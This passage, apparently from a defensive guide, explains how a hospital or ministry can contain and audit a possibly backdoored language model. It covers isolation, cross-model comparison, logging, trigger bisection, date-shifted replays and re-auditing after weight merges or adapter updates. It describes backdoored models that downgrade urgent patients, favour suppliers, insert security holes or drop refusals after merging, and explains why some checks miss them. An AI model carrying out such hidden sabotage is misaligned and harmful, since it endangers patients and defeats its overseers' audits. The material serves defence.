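A recipient can also respond to an alarm without finding out whether it is real. If the hospital receives 500 letters a day and staff sort every flagged letter by hand, a 5% false alarm rate gives them 25 extra letters a day to sort. That is a reasonable amount of extra work to keep suspicious letters away from the model. The hospital should set the alarm threshold using its own letters, because the false alarm rates above varied widely with the model and the task.

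### Limiting what a hidden fault can do

Some precautions don't depend on recognising a trigger. Cutting the model off from the internet stops it from sending secrets to an outside address and from fetching web pages that contain a trigger. It doesn't block triggers in documents that staff load, such as a supplier's bid. And if an isolated coding assistant writes a security hole into a program, attackers can still exploit it once the program is connected to the internet.

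The recipient can also limit how the model's answers are used. The hospital could let the model move a letter up the queue but never below the place set by the referring doctor's urgency mark. A backdoor could then no longer mark a heart patient as routine, though it could still delay that patient by moving many other letters ahead. The ministry can require a person to review all code and award every contract. This works better against crude sabotage than against a slight preference between two nearly equal bids, which a reviewer would have no reason to question.

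The recipient can compare the model's answers with those of a second model from another developer. The comparison should cover decisions, not wording, because two clean models seldom phrase an answer the same way. CleanGen, an earlier method, compares the probability the model gives each token with the probability a trusted reference model gives it. In tests by Pang and colleagues, CleanGen wrongly flagged 76% of ordinary instructions on one family of models and 100% on the other. Wang and colleagues found that it made answers take 2.4 times as long.

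At the hospital, both models can sort every letter, and staff can read those the models sort differently. If two models without hidden behavior differ on 5% of letters, staff would again have 25 to read a day. The ministry can also look for a pattern in the disagreements. Suppose the two models disagree on 100 comparisons involving one supplier, and the sealed model favors that supplier in 70 of them. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, even with 40 suppliers to check, but the second model may be the biased one. The ministry would need a third model or a careful human review to find out. Comparison also misses any fault that both models share, for instance because both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages.

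### Keeping logs and repeating the audit

Logs make a harmful answer much easier to investigate, though they can't prevent the first one. For every request, the recipient should keep the full input, including the system prompt, documents and tool results, along with the answer, the random seed and the hash of the model. The model should have no way to alter these records. If an average record takes 20 kilobytes, 5,000 requests a day fill only about 36 gigabytes a year. Protecting the records is harder than storing them because they contain patients' details or confidential bids, so the recipient has to restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

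Suppose a doctor notices that the model marked an obviously urgent letter as routine. The hospital can replay the letter with half of the text removed and see whether the mistake remains. By repeatedly keeping the half that still causes it, staff can narrow a 2,000-word letter down to a single word in about 11 steps. This works only if the trigger is one short piece of text and removing the rest doesn't itself change the right answer. Finding a two-part trigger takes more work. The hospital can then search its logs for other letters with the same feature, correct those decisions, and send the cases to the developer, who may be able to work out a broader rule from them. If someone later publishes a better detector, the hospital can run it on the old logs too.

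The recipient can test for a backdoor triggered by a date before that date arrives. Each month, the ministry could replay some recent requests with every date moved a year ahead and compare the answers. Some answers will change for good reasons, such as an expired deadline, so a person has to read the differences. The test will miss a trigger set for a date the ministry didn't try.

Every update needs a new audit, even if each part passed on its own. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until someone merges the model's weights with another model's. Adapters carry a similar risk. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* reports an experiment that combined a harmless adapter with a backdoored one. One model refused 98% to 99% of harmful test requests before the merge but only 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy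 on ordinary questions fell by about one percentage point, too little to raise suspicion in a routine quality check.

An update that is supposed to remove a backdoor needs the same scrutiny. The same researchers further trained five backdoored models on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. In one model, the trigger's success rate fell from 56% to 6%. In the other four it rose slightly, and one of those then complied with every harmful test request, with or without the trigger. If a developer offers a repaired model, the recipient should replay the logged requests that exposed the fault, try variations of them, and then repeat the full audit.
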